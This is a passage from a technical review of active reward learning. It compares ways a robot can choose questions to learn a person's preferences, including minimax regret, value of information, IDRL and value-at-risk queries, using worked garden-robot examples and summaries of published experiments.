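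In a second test, a simulated system divided computing resources between two servers. Each answer would require a server to run intensive calculations, so the number of questions matters even though no person is involved. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. Questions guided by maximin policies covered 68%.

The rule's weakness is that it assumes every answer is correct. Suppose the shortcut is worth 10 but the owner mistakenly says it is worth less than 4. The robot rules out the true reward function, concludes that its regret is zero and stops asking, although it now loses 4 points on every trip. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. They also point out that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, for example by calling a place good because it leads somewhere good.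 Their bound queries do not solve this problem.

Computation is another limit, since the exact calculation is feasible only for small decision processes, though an approximation was within 10% of the exact result on average. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, also note that the current-solution rule has no strong guarantee about how much regret will remain after the answer. The robot can instead calculate the minimax regret after each possible answer and choose the question whose worst answer leaves the least regret, but this usually takes more computation.

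### The expected value of information

A robot that has a posterior over rewards can use averages instead of worst cases. The *expected value of information* of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi,R)\mid a\big] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi,R)\big]$$

The first term is the return the robot expects if it chooses its policy after hearing the answer $a$. The second is the return it expects if it chooses now.

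This equals the expected fall in Bayesian regret. The Bayesian regret of the robot's best policy is the average return the robot would get if it knew the true reward, minus the return it expects from that policy. An answer may raise or lower the first term, but these changes average out to zero over the possible answers, so any expected fall in regret must come from the robot choosing a better policy.

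In the garden, the robot originally assigned a probability of 0.7 to *haste* and 0.3 to *flowers*, so it would have taken the shortcut, with a Bayesian regret of 2.4 points. It could ask the owner to compare the two routes.

| Answer | Probability | Best route afterwards | Remaining Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.64 | Shortcut | 0.56 |
| Path | 0.36 | Path | 1.17 |

The expected regret after the answer is 0.64 × 0.56 + 0.36 × 1.17 = 0.78. The question therefore reduces expected regret by 2.4 − 0.78 = 1.62 points, while the question about the gravel does not reduce it.

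The result is in the same units as the reward, so the robot can compare it with the burden of asking, which it cannot do with an information gain of 0.33 bits. If answering is as bad for the owner as losing 1 point, the robot should ask about the two routes even if it will make the trip only once, and the answer is worth more if it will make the trip many times. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) likewise treats the expected value of information as useful for deciding when to stop asking.

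Information gain and the value of information sometimes rank measurements in the same order. *UpliftMem* (2026), a paper about choosing which memories an AI agent should retrieve, analyses one such case, in which the agent must choose between two options and can measure the difference in their value. The two measures still differ in size, because a perfectly exact measurement of a continuous quantity gives infinite information, but its value cannot exceed what the agent expects to lose by not knowing which option is better. The agreement holds only for a fixed pair of options, so it does not extend to a choice between asking about the gravel and asking about the flower bed.

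Most methods apply the rule greedily. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), a paper on product recommendations, points out that this can miss two questions that are valuable only together.

### Offering choices and asking questions

The value of information takes a lot of computation to calculate because the robot must find the best policy for every possible answer to every possible question. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) gives an easier method for questions that ask a person to pick their favourite from a set. Its example is a website that shows a customer a few products, both to offer something the customer is likely to buy and to learn from the choice. The paper proves that the same set of products is best for both aims, although they seem to conflict.

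The site values a set as an offer by calculating the expected reward of the product that the customer picks, so a good set should suit different possible customers. Suppose the garden has a second shortcut that is always 0.2 points worse than the first. The two shortcuts have the highest expected rewards, 6.4 and 6.2, compared with 6 for the path. But every owner would choose the first shortcut over the second, so offering both is worth no more than offering the first alone, and asking an owner to choose between them would reveal nothing. If the robot offers the first shortcut and the path to an owner who never makes mistakes, it can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points. When the same set is used as a question, the answer reveals which kind of owner the robot has and removes all 2.4 points of regret.

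If people choose correctly, the best set of routes to offer is also a best question to ask. For any set of routes used as a question, we can form a new set from the routes the robot would take after each possible answer. A person who chooses freely from the new set does at least as well as one who has to accept the robot's route after answering. Offering the new set is therefore worth at least as much as asking about the old one, so no question is worth more than the best offer. Asking about any set is also worth at least as much as offering it, because the robot can always take the route the person picked.

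*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarises this result alongside a similar one for minimax regret. The Bayesian result still holds if people choose each wrong option with a small fixed probability, as long as the set may contain fewer options than the limit. If people's mistakes follow the logistic curve, the best set to offer is close to the best question. The paper also compares how long different methods take to choose a set.

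| Method | 187 products | 506 products |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best offer | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Greedy search for a good offer | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The greedy search builds the set one product at a time. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which uses the same approach to suggest courses of action to people, gives the standard guarantee that if people choose correctly, the greedy set is worth at least 63% as much as the best set. *Query iteration* repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set stops changing. It is faster but has no such guarantee, because it may stop at a set that is not the best.

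The theorem applies only when every option in the question is one the robot could finally choose. It doesn't cover ratings, or comparisons of short clips that show only part of a task. For complete routes, it implies that the question should offer routes that together would suit as many of the likely owners as possible, with more weight on owners who would lose more from the wrong route.

### The worst mix-up between two users

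Wilde, Kulić and Smith also show the person complete routes, but choose them by a different score. Their robot learns the weights of a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, from comparisons between two paths. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of weight vectors, each standing for a possible user, and calculate the best path for each.
2. For every pair of possible users, calculate how badly each user's best path would suit the other.
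3. Add the two results and multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both users.
4. Show the person the two paths with the highest score.
5. Update the probabilities, assuming that the person picks the path with the lower cost 85% of the time.
6. After a fixed number of questions, take the path that is best for the average weights.

If path $P$ is best for weights $w^P$ and path $Q$ is best for weights $w^Q$, the regret of taking $P$ when the user wants $Q$ is a ratio of costs:

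$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)}$$

The score of the pair after $k$ answers $U^k$ is

$$P(w^P \mid U^k)\,P(w^Q \mid U^k)\,\big[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\big]$$

The probabilities let the robot learn from answers that may be wrong. Each answer multiplies a possible user's probability by 0.85 if that user would agree with it and by 0.15 if not. A mix-up involving a user who disagrees with one answer therefore has to be almost six times as bad to get the same score as one involving a user who agrees.

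The rule also tends to produce easy questions. If path $P$ would be a terrible choice for someone who wants path $Q$, and $Q$ would be a terrible choice for someone who wants $P$, both people can easily tell the paths apart. Information gain also favours easy questions, but this rule does so without calculating how likely the person is to make a mistake.

However, this score is a heuristic based on a maximum. It does not average over all possible users or account for what the robot would do after each answer, so it is not the expected value of information, and it can select a question that has no value. Suppose the garden robot's sample contains ten equally probable users, of whom eight want the path, one wants the shortcut and one wants the route behind the greenhouse. A wrong route loses 4 points, except that the shortcut user and the greenhouse user each lose 5 if they get the other's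 route. In the table, regret is a difference in points, and users answer accurately, picking at random when they like both options equally.

| Comparison | Maximum-regret score | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or greenhouse? | 0.1 × 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 0.10 | 0 |
| Shortcut or path? | 0.1 × 0.1 × (4 + 4) = 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Greenhouse or path? | 0.1 × 0.1 × (4 + 4) = 0.08 | 0.4 |

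The rule selects the first comparison, even though the path remains the best choice after either answer. The score is calculated from two sampled users at a time, so it leaves out the other seven who also want the path. The answer still rules out one of the two unusual users, so the robot may make progress with its next question.

The final choice in step 6 also differs from the choice of questions in that it guards against the average loss rather than the worst case. By Ramachandran and Amir's result, the path that is best for the average weights has the lowest Bayesian regret, provided that regret is measured as a difference.

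### Testing the maximum-regret rule

Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with Bıyık and colleagues' version of information gain on three simulated tasks. In *Driver*, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe the car's path. *Extended Driver* adds features such as acceleration and distance travelled. In *Mobile*, a robot crosses an area with 18 zones that the user may want it to use or avoid, so there are 19 weights to learn, one for each zone and one for travel time.

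They measured success mainly by *path error*, how much more the learned path costs the user than the best path, as a fraction of the best path's cost. They also measured *weight error*, which is based on the angle between the learned and true weights. Each run lasted ten questions, and they repeated each of the two driving experiments 200 times.

| Task | Path error with maximum regret | Path error with information gain | Mean probability of a correct answer, maximum regret | Mean probability of a correct answer, information gain |
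|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower from question 2 to 8 | Slightly lower in the last two questions | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Extended Driver | Close to 0 by question 8 | Little progress after question 6, median about 0.05 at the end | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mobile | Nearly all runs at 0 after 5 questions | Median 0 but mean about 0.15 at question 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In Driver, the two rules performed nearly equally, although information gain led to more accurate weights. In Mobile, both rules learned the weights equally badly, yet the maximum-regret rule found good paths much sooner. This supports the argument that a robot can act well without an accurate reward function. The maximum-regret rule also worked with a slightly wrong response model, since the simulated users' errors followed the logistic curve while the robot assumed a constant 85% chance of a correct answer.

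The robots chose from paths that the researchers had calculated beforehand. In the driving tasks, a robot using maximum regret chose from the best paths of 200 possible users, while one using information gain chose from 500,000 random pairs. The researchers report that giving information gain the same 200 paths did not change its results, so the difference does not seem to have given maximum regret an unfair advantage. In Mobile, both rules used the same 5 to 32 paths, depending on the start and goal. Five paths make only ten pairs, so a robot with five paths could ask about every pair within its ten questions. The result gives little idea of how maximum regret would do when a robot must search a very large set of paths.

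The advantage in Extended Driver also did not appear in the 2021 slider study by Wilde and colleagues, where the two rules led to equally good driving on a similar task. In that study, both rules chose from the same 200 paths. It also asked twice as many questions, so the maximum-regret rule may mainly save questions at the start.

The 2020 experiments used only simulated users, whose weights were random, so some of them were drivers who wanted the car to leave the road. The researchers called for a user study, but their later studies with sliders did not fill this gap.

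Another problem with measuring regret as a ratio is that adding the same amount to the cost of every path changes the ratios, even though it doesn't change which path anyone prefers. Suppose the wrong path costs one user 2 instead of 1, and another user 15 instead of 10. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the first mistake looks worse. If every path costs 10 more, the ratios become 1.09 and 1.25, and the second looks worse. A ratio also makes no sense if the best path's cost is zero or negative, which can happen when some zones carry a reward.

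In the 2021 study, the researchers defined regret as a difference, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. But doubling all of a user's weights doubles their regret without changing which path they prefer, so the designer must put the possible users on a common scale before comparing how much each would lose.

### Does a good path mean a good path elsewhere?

Regret in one situation might be a poor guide to regret in another, such as when a robot later has to fetch tools from the garage. Wilde and colleagues tested this by generating 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users. They measured each estimate's errors in one training scene and the resulting path errors in other scenes. The table shows how strongly the two sets of errors correlated.

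| Task | Training path error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile | No correlation | No correlation |

In the driving tasks, an estimate that led to good driving in one scene usually led to good driving in the others, while the weight error was a poor predictor unless it was close to zero. In Driver, however, the new scenes differed only in the other car's starting position. Features such as speed and distance to the other car matter in all of them, so the test was fairly easy.

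Mobile is closer to the garage example. Each feature concerns one zone, so a robot with a new start and goal may cross zones it has never asked about. The researchers conclude that learning about one task may give too little information for another. Asking only about the current task is therefore a good choice if later tasks involve the same features, but the robot may have to start asking again if they don't.

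### Asking where a mistake could be costly

Regret can also tell a robot where to ask for a demonstration. According to Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh had already chosen behaviour queries by their expected gain in value. This is slow because the robot must update its beliefs for every action that the person might choose in every state. Brown and colleagues instead score each state by how much the robot might lose there with its current policy:

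1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, and find the best policy $\pi$ for the most probable one.
2. For each state $s$ and each sampled reward function $R$, calculate the loss $V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$ from following this policy instead of the best policy for $R$.
3. For each state, find the loss that the robot has a 95% chance of not exceeding. This is the *value at risk*.
4. Ask what to do in the state with the highest value at risk.
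5. Stop when no state has a value at risk above a limit set by the designer.

Fallible answers can reduce value at risk, but not maximum regret. After the garden's owner has picked the path once, the robot takes the path and assigns a probability of 0.29 to *haste*. The value at risk is 4 points, because there is more than a 5% chance of losing that much. Two more answers in favour of the path reduce the probability of *haste* to about 0.01, so the value at risk falls to zero, while the maximum regret is still 4. The robot can also tell the owner how much it might lose, in points or as a percentage of the best possible return.

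On 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, the value-at-risk rule reduced policy loss faster than random questions or the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues. A small example shows why. From some states, every route passes over a blue cell, so uncertainty about that cell's value does not affect how well the robot can do. With the entropy rule, the robot asks about two such states in a row, whereas with the value-at-risk rule it asks about one and then about a state where a yellow cell might matter.

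Brown and colleagues also let the robot act out a short run from the riskiest state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. An older method that chose such runs by information gain learned more from each answer, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, while the new rule took 0.01 seconds. When people answer within seconds, a slightly less informative question may be better than a 14-minute wait. Random runs did almost as well on these grids. The researchers attribute this to densely spread rewards, which made almost any run informative. On a grid with sparse rewards and questions about single actions, random choice needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

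The researchers also had a robot learn where to put a vase and a spoon on a crowded table. It considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. This led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements, and the robot's estimated limit stayed above its actual worst error. However, the demonstrations came from simulated people who followed the reward model that the robot assumed. A real person with different habits could make the posterior, and therefore the limit, wrong.

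The value at risk also does not reflect how large the rarest losses are. If the robot has a 4% chance of losing 1,000 points and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk is zero, although the expected loss is 40 points. Another problem is that the score covers everything that may happen after a state, so a robot may ask what to do at the shed, where its action is already right, because it might make a mistake further along the route. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating immediate regret, but this brought no clear advantage in their tests.

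### Labels for an exploring robot

An underwater robot that photographs the sea floor can send its operator only a few images during a mission. The operator labels each image as interesting or not, and the robot uses the labels to predict where it will find more interesting things. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, simulated such a robot to compare a regret-based rule for choosing which images to send with one based on information gain.

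For each image without a label, the robot imagines receiving each of the two labels. It retrains its model, plans a new route and compares this with its present route:

$$h(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\hat{R}_{y}(\tau_{y}) - \hat{R}_{y}(\tau_0)\big]$$

Here $z$ describes the image, $y$ is the imagined label, $\tau_0$ is the present route, $\tau_y$ is the new route, and $\hat{R}_y$ is the reward that the retrained model predicts. Suppose an image has a 30% chance of being interesting. If it is, the robot would switch to a route that it expects to be 5 points better, and if not, it would keep its present route. The score is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. This score is the expected value of information for the robot's next choice of route, except that the robot uses its single best model instead of a full posterior.

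Jamieson and colleagues ran 69,120 simulated missions, half with artificial maps and half with a map of a real coral reef near Hawaii. At every communication speed, the robot collected at least as much reward with the regret-based rule as with random selection, evenly spaced selection or information gain, and in some conditions it collected up to 17% more than with the next-best method. When communication was fast, the operator could label almost every image, so the choice of rule made little difference. When communication was very slow, the mission ended before the robot had learned much under any rule.

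The robot that used information gain nevertheless learned a better model of what interested the operator. Jamieson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions by information gain when training before a mission and by regret during one. Their simulated robots had to earn reward while learning, so a label that improved the route early could increase reward over more of the mission. A robot that kept its model for a second mission might benefit more from the better model, but the experiments ended after a single mission.

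## Choosing the question that tells most about the best policy

A robot that chooses questions to learn as much as possible about the reward may ask about gravel it will never cross. Regret-based rules avoid this, but several work with only one kind of question or need a new policy for every answer the person might give. Another approach chooses questions by how much information they give about what the robot should do. The main method of this kind is Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), by Lindner and colleagues. It takes two policies, either of which might be the best, and chooses the question that reveals most about the difference in their returns.

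### Which policy is best, and by how much

A simpler rule would choose the question whose answer $a$ gives the highest information gain about which policy is best, $I(\pi^*; a)$. The question about the gravel would score zero, because the same route to the house is best whatever the owner says.

Lindner and colleagues reject this rule for two reasons. Even a small grid has far too many policies for the robot to keep a probability for each, and knowing which policy is best hardly matters if the top policies have almost the same return.

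Suppose the garden robot has to decide whether to cross the flower bed and which way to face when it parks at the house. It has no idea which option the owner prefers in either case. Its beliefs about the differences in return are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 4 points between crossing the bed and going round, and 0.1 points between the two ways of parking. The two choices give four policies, all equally likely to be the best. The owner always answers correctly. The third column of the table is about two policies that differ in both choices. Before the robot asks anything, the difference in their returns has a variance of 16.01.

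| Question | Information about which policy is best | Remaining variance of the difference in return | Expected gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way should I park? | 1 bit | 16.00 | 0.04 points |
| Across the bed or round it? | 1 bit | 5.8 | 1.6 points |

An answer to either question halves the number of policies that could be best, so each question gives one bit of information about which policy is best. But the answer about the flower bed is worth 40 times as much to the robot, and the variance reflects this.

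Entropy depends on how much return is at stake here because the robot's beliefs are continuous. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian adds one bit to its entropy. If the robot had only two candidate reward functions, the difference in return would have at most two possible values, and its entropy would be the same whether those values were 0.1 or 10 points apart. Variance is therefore a better measure when the designer uses a short list of candidates.

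Bajgar and colleagues handle small differences with a threshold for immediate regret. A loss just above the threshold counts the same as one a hundred times larger, which suits a designer who wants a guarantee that losses stay below a limit. While learning, their agent plans to take the action most likely to be best in each state, even if another action has a higher average return. Every action in its current policy therefore has some chance of being right, which the proof of their guarantee requires.

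### How IDRL chooses a question

IDRL works with any kind of question for which the robot has a response model:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior. In most of the smaller experiments, Lindner and colleagues drew five.
2. Find the best policy for each one. These are the *candidate policies*.
3. For every pair of candidates, calculate how uncertain the difference in their returns is, and select the most uncertain pair.
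4. For every available question, calculate how much information the answer should give about that difference, and ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat.
6. When the questions run out, find the best policy for the average reward function under the posterior.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\, a_q\big)$$

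where $a_q$ is the answer to question $q$. By Ramachandran and Amir's result, the policy in the last step has the lowest Bayesian regret.

The food-gathering robot shows why step 4 uses the difference between the two returns rather than the returns themselves. A rating of the cherry would make the robot more certain of both returns but wouldn't help it choose between the routes. With IDRL, the robot asks only about the apple and the corn, so it needs two questions instead of four.

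The sampling in the first two steps helps keep the robot from picking two policies when it already knows which is better but not by how much. Step 3 alone would not prevent this, because it considers only how uncertain the difference between them is. But each candidate is the best policy for at least one sampled reward function, so for any two candidates, each is at least as good as the other under at least one sample. This protection weakens if the robot keeps using old candidates after its beliefs have changed.

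### Why the rule reduces to variances

If the robot models the reward as a Gaussian process, it can calculate both scores exactly. Let $v$ list, for each state, how much more often the first policy visits it than the second, with later visits discounted. The difference in return is $v \cdot r$, where $r$ lists the rewards of the states. When the beliefs about $r$ are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the difference is Gaussian too, with variance $v^{\top}\Sigma v$. Its entropy is

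$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e\, v^{\top}\Sigma v\big)$$

(here $\pi$ is the number 3.14). This rises with the variance, so the most uncertain pair is simply the one with the largest variance, and the most informative question is the one that leaves the smallest variance. If a question asks for a weighted sum of rewards with weights $c$, and the person's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance is

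$$v^{\top}\Sigma v - \frac{(v^{\top}\Sigma c)^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma c + \sigma^2}$$

Because this formula does not include the person's answer, the robot can score a question without computing a new policy for each possible answer. Expected policy divergence requires that computation.

Suppose the food-gathering robot's belief about each food has a standard deviation of 2 points, a person's rating has an error of 1 point, and the beliefs about different foods are independent. The difference in return between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so its variance starts at 4 + 4 = 8. The last row of the table shows a slider question, where the person says how much better one food is than the other, also with an error of 1 point.

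| Question | Information about the reward | Information about the difference in return | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 1.16 bits | 0 bits | 8 |
| Rate the pear | 1.16 bits | 0 bits | 8 |
| Rate the apple | 1.16 bits | 0.37 bits | 4.8 |
| Rate the corn | 1.16 bits | 0.37 bits | 4.8 |
| How much better is the apple than the corn? | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.9 |

All four ratings would give the same amount of information about the reward. Ratings of the apple and the corn would give more information about the difference in return than the other two, and together they would reduce the variance to 1.6. The slider question does better than both ratings together because it asks directly for the quantity the robot needs.

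The robot may also have reason to ask about an item that neither route reaches. If it believes that people who like apples usually like pears, with a correlation of 0.9, a person's rating of the pear would reduce the variance from 8 to 5.4. A rating of the apple would still be better, but asking about the pear would be sensible if the robot had no apple to show.

A person who picks one of two options doesn't give a number, so the exact formula doesn't apply. Lindner and colleagues approximate this case by assuming that the probability of choosing the first option rises linearly with the difference in reward, instead of following the logistic curve. They then treat the choice as a very noisy measurement of that difference.

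They also point out that the problem resembles one from the study of *bandits*, in which a learner looks for the best of several options through noisy measurements. In one variant, the learner can't measure the options directly and has to judge them from other measurements, much as a robot has to judge whole policies from ratings of single foods. An existing algorithm for this variant drops options once they are clearly behind. IDRL instead considers only policies that are the best for some sampled reward function, so poor policies drop out. The paper gives no limit on how many questions IDRL may need.

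### Tests of IDRL

In all the tests, a computer answered the questions using a hidden reward function. The simplest tests were small worlds, two of which isolate particular mistakes in choosing questions:

- In the first, the agent moves along a line of 20 states. In the first ten, it moves right whatever it does, so their rewards cannot affect its decisions and questions about them are wasted.
- In the second, it chooses between two corridors and then wanders at random inside the one it chose. One corridor contains the state with the highest reward, but the other has the higher average. A rule that searches for the highest reward therefore asks about the wrong thing.

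Lindner and colleagues also used 10 by 10 grids with random walls and 20 objects, some of which the agent might be unable to reach. IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the other rules in all of these worlds. Its estimate of the reward over the whole world was usually less accurate, as expected from a method that doesn't try to learn what doesn't affect the choice of policy.

The gains were largest in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The robot could ask for ratings of short clips of movement. Lindner and colleagues tested two robot bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". The table shows the regret of the learned policy after 20 questions. *Expected improvement* is a rule that favours clips likely to get a higher rating than any so far.

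| Rule | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The reward had 39 unknown weights, three for each cell, so 20 ratings could not cover the whole corridor. The other rules spread their questions evenly along it. IDRL first chose clips near the robot's starting position, because the robot hardly moved under its early policies, and chose clips from cells further along once the robot had learned to reach them. The task therefore suits IDRL well, and the gain would probably be smaller where every part of the reward affects the policy from the start.

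IDRL took about 40 hours per run to get these results, compared with two or three for the other rules. Updating the candidates only once cut a run to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but the regret was much higher. The old candidates probably led the robot to ask about policies it could already have ruled out. For the swimmer, four updates kept almost all the benefit.

In Driver, the car simulation that Wilde and colleagues also used, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. This fits the earlier finding that maximum regret and information gain perform about equally well there. IDRL also beat maximum regret, but this is weak evidence. Wilde and colleagues had not published their code, so Lindner and colleagues wrote their own implementation of maximum regret. It performed worse than the original paper had reported, and they could not investigate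 why.

The hardest tests were eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which the agent had to learn to control simulated bodies from 1,400 comparisons of short clips. The reward model was a neural network, with a Gaussian approximation for the uncertainty in its last layer. Averaged over the eight tasks, IDRL led to good policies faster than random questions or information gain about the reward. The results for single tasks varied a lot:

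- In Hopper, where a one-legged body has to hop forward, IDRL was clearly better than the other rules.
- In Walker2d, where a two-legged body has to walk, the rules performed about equally well.
- In a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body has to run, IDRL did worse than random questions.

HalfCheetah was also the only task on which the researchers tuned their experimental settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain IDRL's result there. But they chose one of the two tuned settings, the number of batches in which answers arrived, by testing random questions, which may have favoured the random rule. Each task had only five runs per rule, so some of the variation could be chance.

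The supply of questions may also have affected the results. IDRL drew clips from its three candidate policies as well as its main policy, while the other rules had only the main policy's clips. Without the extra clips, IDRL usually did worse, but it did better in the swimming task. The researchers suspect that much of the variation comes from which clips are available rather than from the rule that chooses among them. The extra policies also increased training time from about 20 hours to about 80.

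Lindner and colleagues describe IDRL as an addition to existing methods, not a replacement. It makes the most sense when a person's time costs far more than a computer's. It also ignores any reward the agent loses while learning, because only the final policy counts.

They also warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for other environments, because it aims at a good policy in only one. They suggest that a later version could look for rewards that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

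### Deciding which rewards count as the same

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer specify what the robot needs to learn by supplying a measure $f(R, R')$ of how well two reward functions agree, for instance on the best route or on how to rank a list of behaviours. The robot doesn't need to tell apart two reward functions that agree perfectly by this measure.

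Ideally, the robot would choose questions that bring its learned reward into agreement with the true one, but it doesn't know the true one. It therefore draws two reward functions from its posterior and treats one as the learned reward and the other as the truth. The best question is the one after which two such draws should agree most:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_a \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\big[P(a \mid R)\,P(a \mid R')\,f(R,R')\big]}{P(a)}$$

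The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule to both draws. Each possible answer $a$ gives more weight to pairs in which both reward functions predict that answer. As with information gain, one sample from the current posterior is enough to score every question.

Suppose the robot in the garden assigns its original probabilities of 0.7 to *haste* and 0.3 to *flowers*, and a probability of 0.5 to the owner minding it driving on the gravel. The gravel matters only for trips to the garage. Let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions have the same best route and 0 otherwise. The table shows the probability that two reward functions drawn from this distribution agree, for two choices of what they must agree on.

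| Question | Agreement on the trip to the house | Agreement on the trips to the house and the garage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Path or shortcut? | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Do you mind the gravel? | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The robot should ask about the path and the shortcut if it will only ever go to the house, but asking about the gravel is better if it will also go to the garage. The designer can prepare the robot for a later job this way without making it learn the entire reward function. But like information about which policy is best, this particular $f$ ignores how much worse a wrong route would be. A designer who cares about that difference should build regret into the measure.

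The paper tests three measures for comparing two reward functions. The first checks whether one reward function predicts the choices that a person with the other reward function would make in a set of comparisons. The second, *EPIC*, is an existing distance that ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as potential shaping. The third compares the probabilities that a Boltzmann person would choose each behaviour from a list under each reward function.

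Information gain about the reward is a special case in which the measure is the logarithm of a reward function's posterior probability. This stretches the definition a little, because such a measure changes with every answer and does not compare two reward functions. The paper also guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, but only if the measure has a property called *adaptive submodularity*, which roughly means that a question never becomes more useful after other answers. The paper notes that the usual selection rules lack this property and does not show that its own three measures have it.

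In each of the three experiments, the robot learned in one setting and then had to use the reward in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a simulation of a robot arm feeding a patient, the robot learned where to hold the spoon by asking about one model of arm and then used the reward on another.
- In a test with comments from the website Reddit, the learner asked about the quality of comments on a forum for veterinary questions, then judged comments on a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the people judging them were simulated.

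The new rules beat information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85% according to the paper. Part of this advantage must come from information about the second setting, where the robot would use the reward. The designer supplied this information through the comparisons or behaviours in the measure, and information gain had no way to use it. The experiments also evaluated the rules on the three measures themselves rather than on the return of a policy, and did not include IDRL, maximum regret or random questions.

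Choosing the right measure may also be hard. In the Reddit test, the rule based on predicted choices ended up ahead even on the score that the rule based on choice probabilities was designed to improve. The paper suggests that greedy selection might be responsible, or that some measures suit some problems better.

### Judging feedback by its use

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also start from what the designer will do with the reward, but they use no probabilities. Their learner knows only the set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that fit the answers so far. A use consists of some things to choose from, such as policies, and a loss $L(R, x)$ for choosing $x$ when the true reward is $R$. They call the smallest worst-case loss that the learner can guarantee the *uninformativeness* of the answers for that use:

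$$\min_{x}\,\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} L(R, x)$$

If the learner is choosing a policy and the loss is regret, this is Regan and Boutilier's minimax regret. Other uses have other losses, such as prediction error when the goal is to predict how much a person prefers one policy to another.

Skalse and colleagues had asked the stricter question of whether every reward function in such a set leads to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which this requirement is too strict. Suppose there are three actions and two possible reward functions, with the following rewards.

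| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The best action is A under the first function and B under the second, so the answers fail the stricter test. Yet a learner that takes A loses at most 0.1, and for most purposes it can stop asking. The best mixture takes A about 91% of the time and B otherwise, and loses at most about 0.09 on average. The paper wrongly claims that choosing A or B with equal probability would be better than always taking A. Under the first function, that would lose 0.5 on average.

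A person's answers can reveal little about the policies a learner needs to compare. In a small simulation, the learner had to predict how much a simulated person preferred always steering right to always steering left on a road with various objects. The true difference in return was 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, all generated at random, any value from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible, so the learner could not tell which policy the person preferred. Its safest prediction was 0.2, the middle of the range, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked any reward function consistent with the answers, as most methods do, could have been wrong by 1.64. IDRL also measures uncertainty about the difference in return between two policies, but it uses the variance instead of the range.

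Lazzati and Metelli calculate how much each possible answer to a question would reduce the uninformativeness, and they choose the question whose least helpful answer reduces it most. They call this reduction "information gain", although it is measured in loss rather than bits. When the goal is to choose a policy, their rule is equivalent to asking the question whose worst answer leaves the least minimax regret. They define the rule but don't test it, and like Regan and Boutilier's method, it relies on every answer being correct.

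If the designer doesn't know in advance exactly how the reward function will be used, Lazzati and Metelli suggest that the learner can aim for one that works for a set of possible uses. For example, if the reward will later judge behaviours that nobody has seen, the loss can be the largest error in return over all possible behaviours. With this loss, the gravel would matter again for the garden robot, because some possible behaviours cross it.

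## A case in which the rules choose different questions

A constructed example shows how much the selection rules can disagree. Its numbers are deliberately extreme, so it does not indicate how often the rules disagree in practice.

A robot has to deliver a parcel to a house. It can ask the owner about three independent facts, and the owner always answers correctly:

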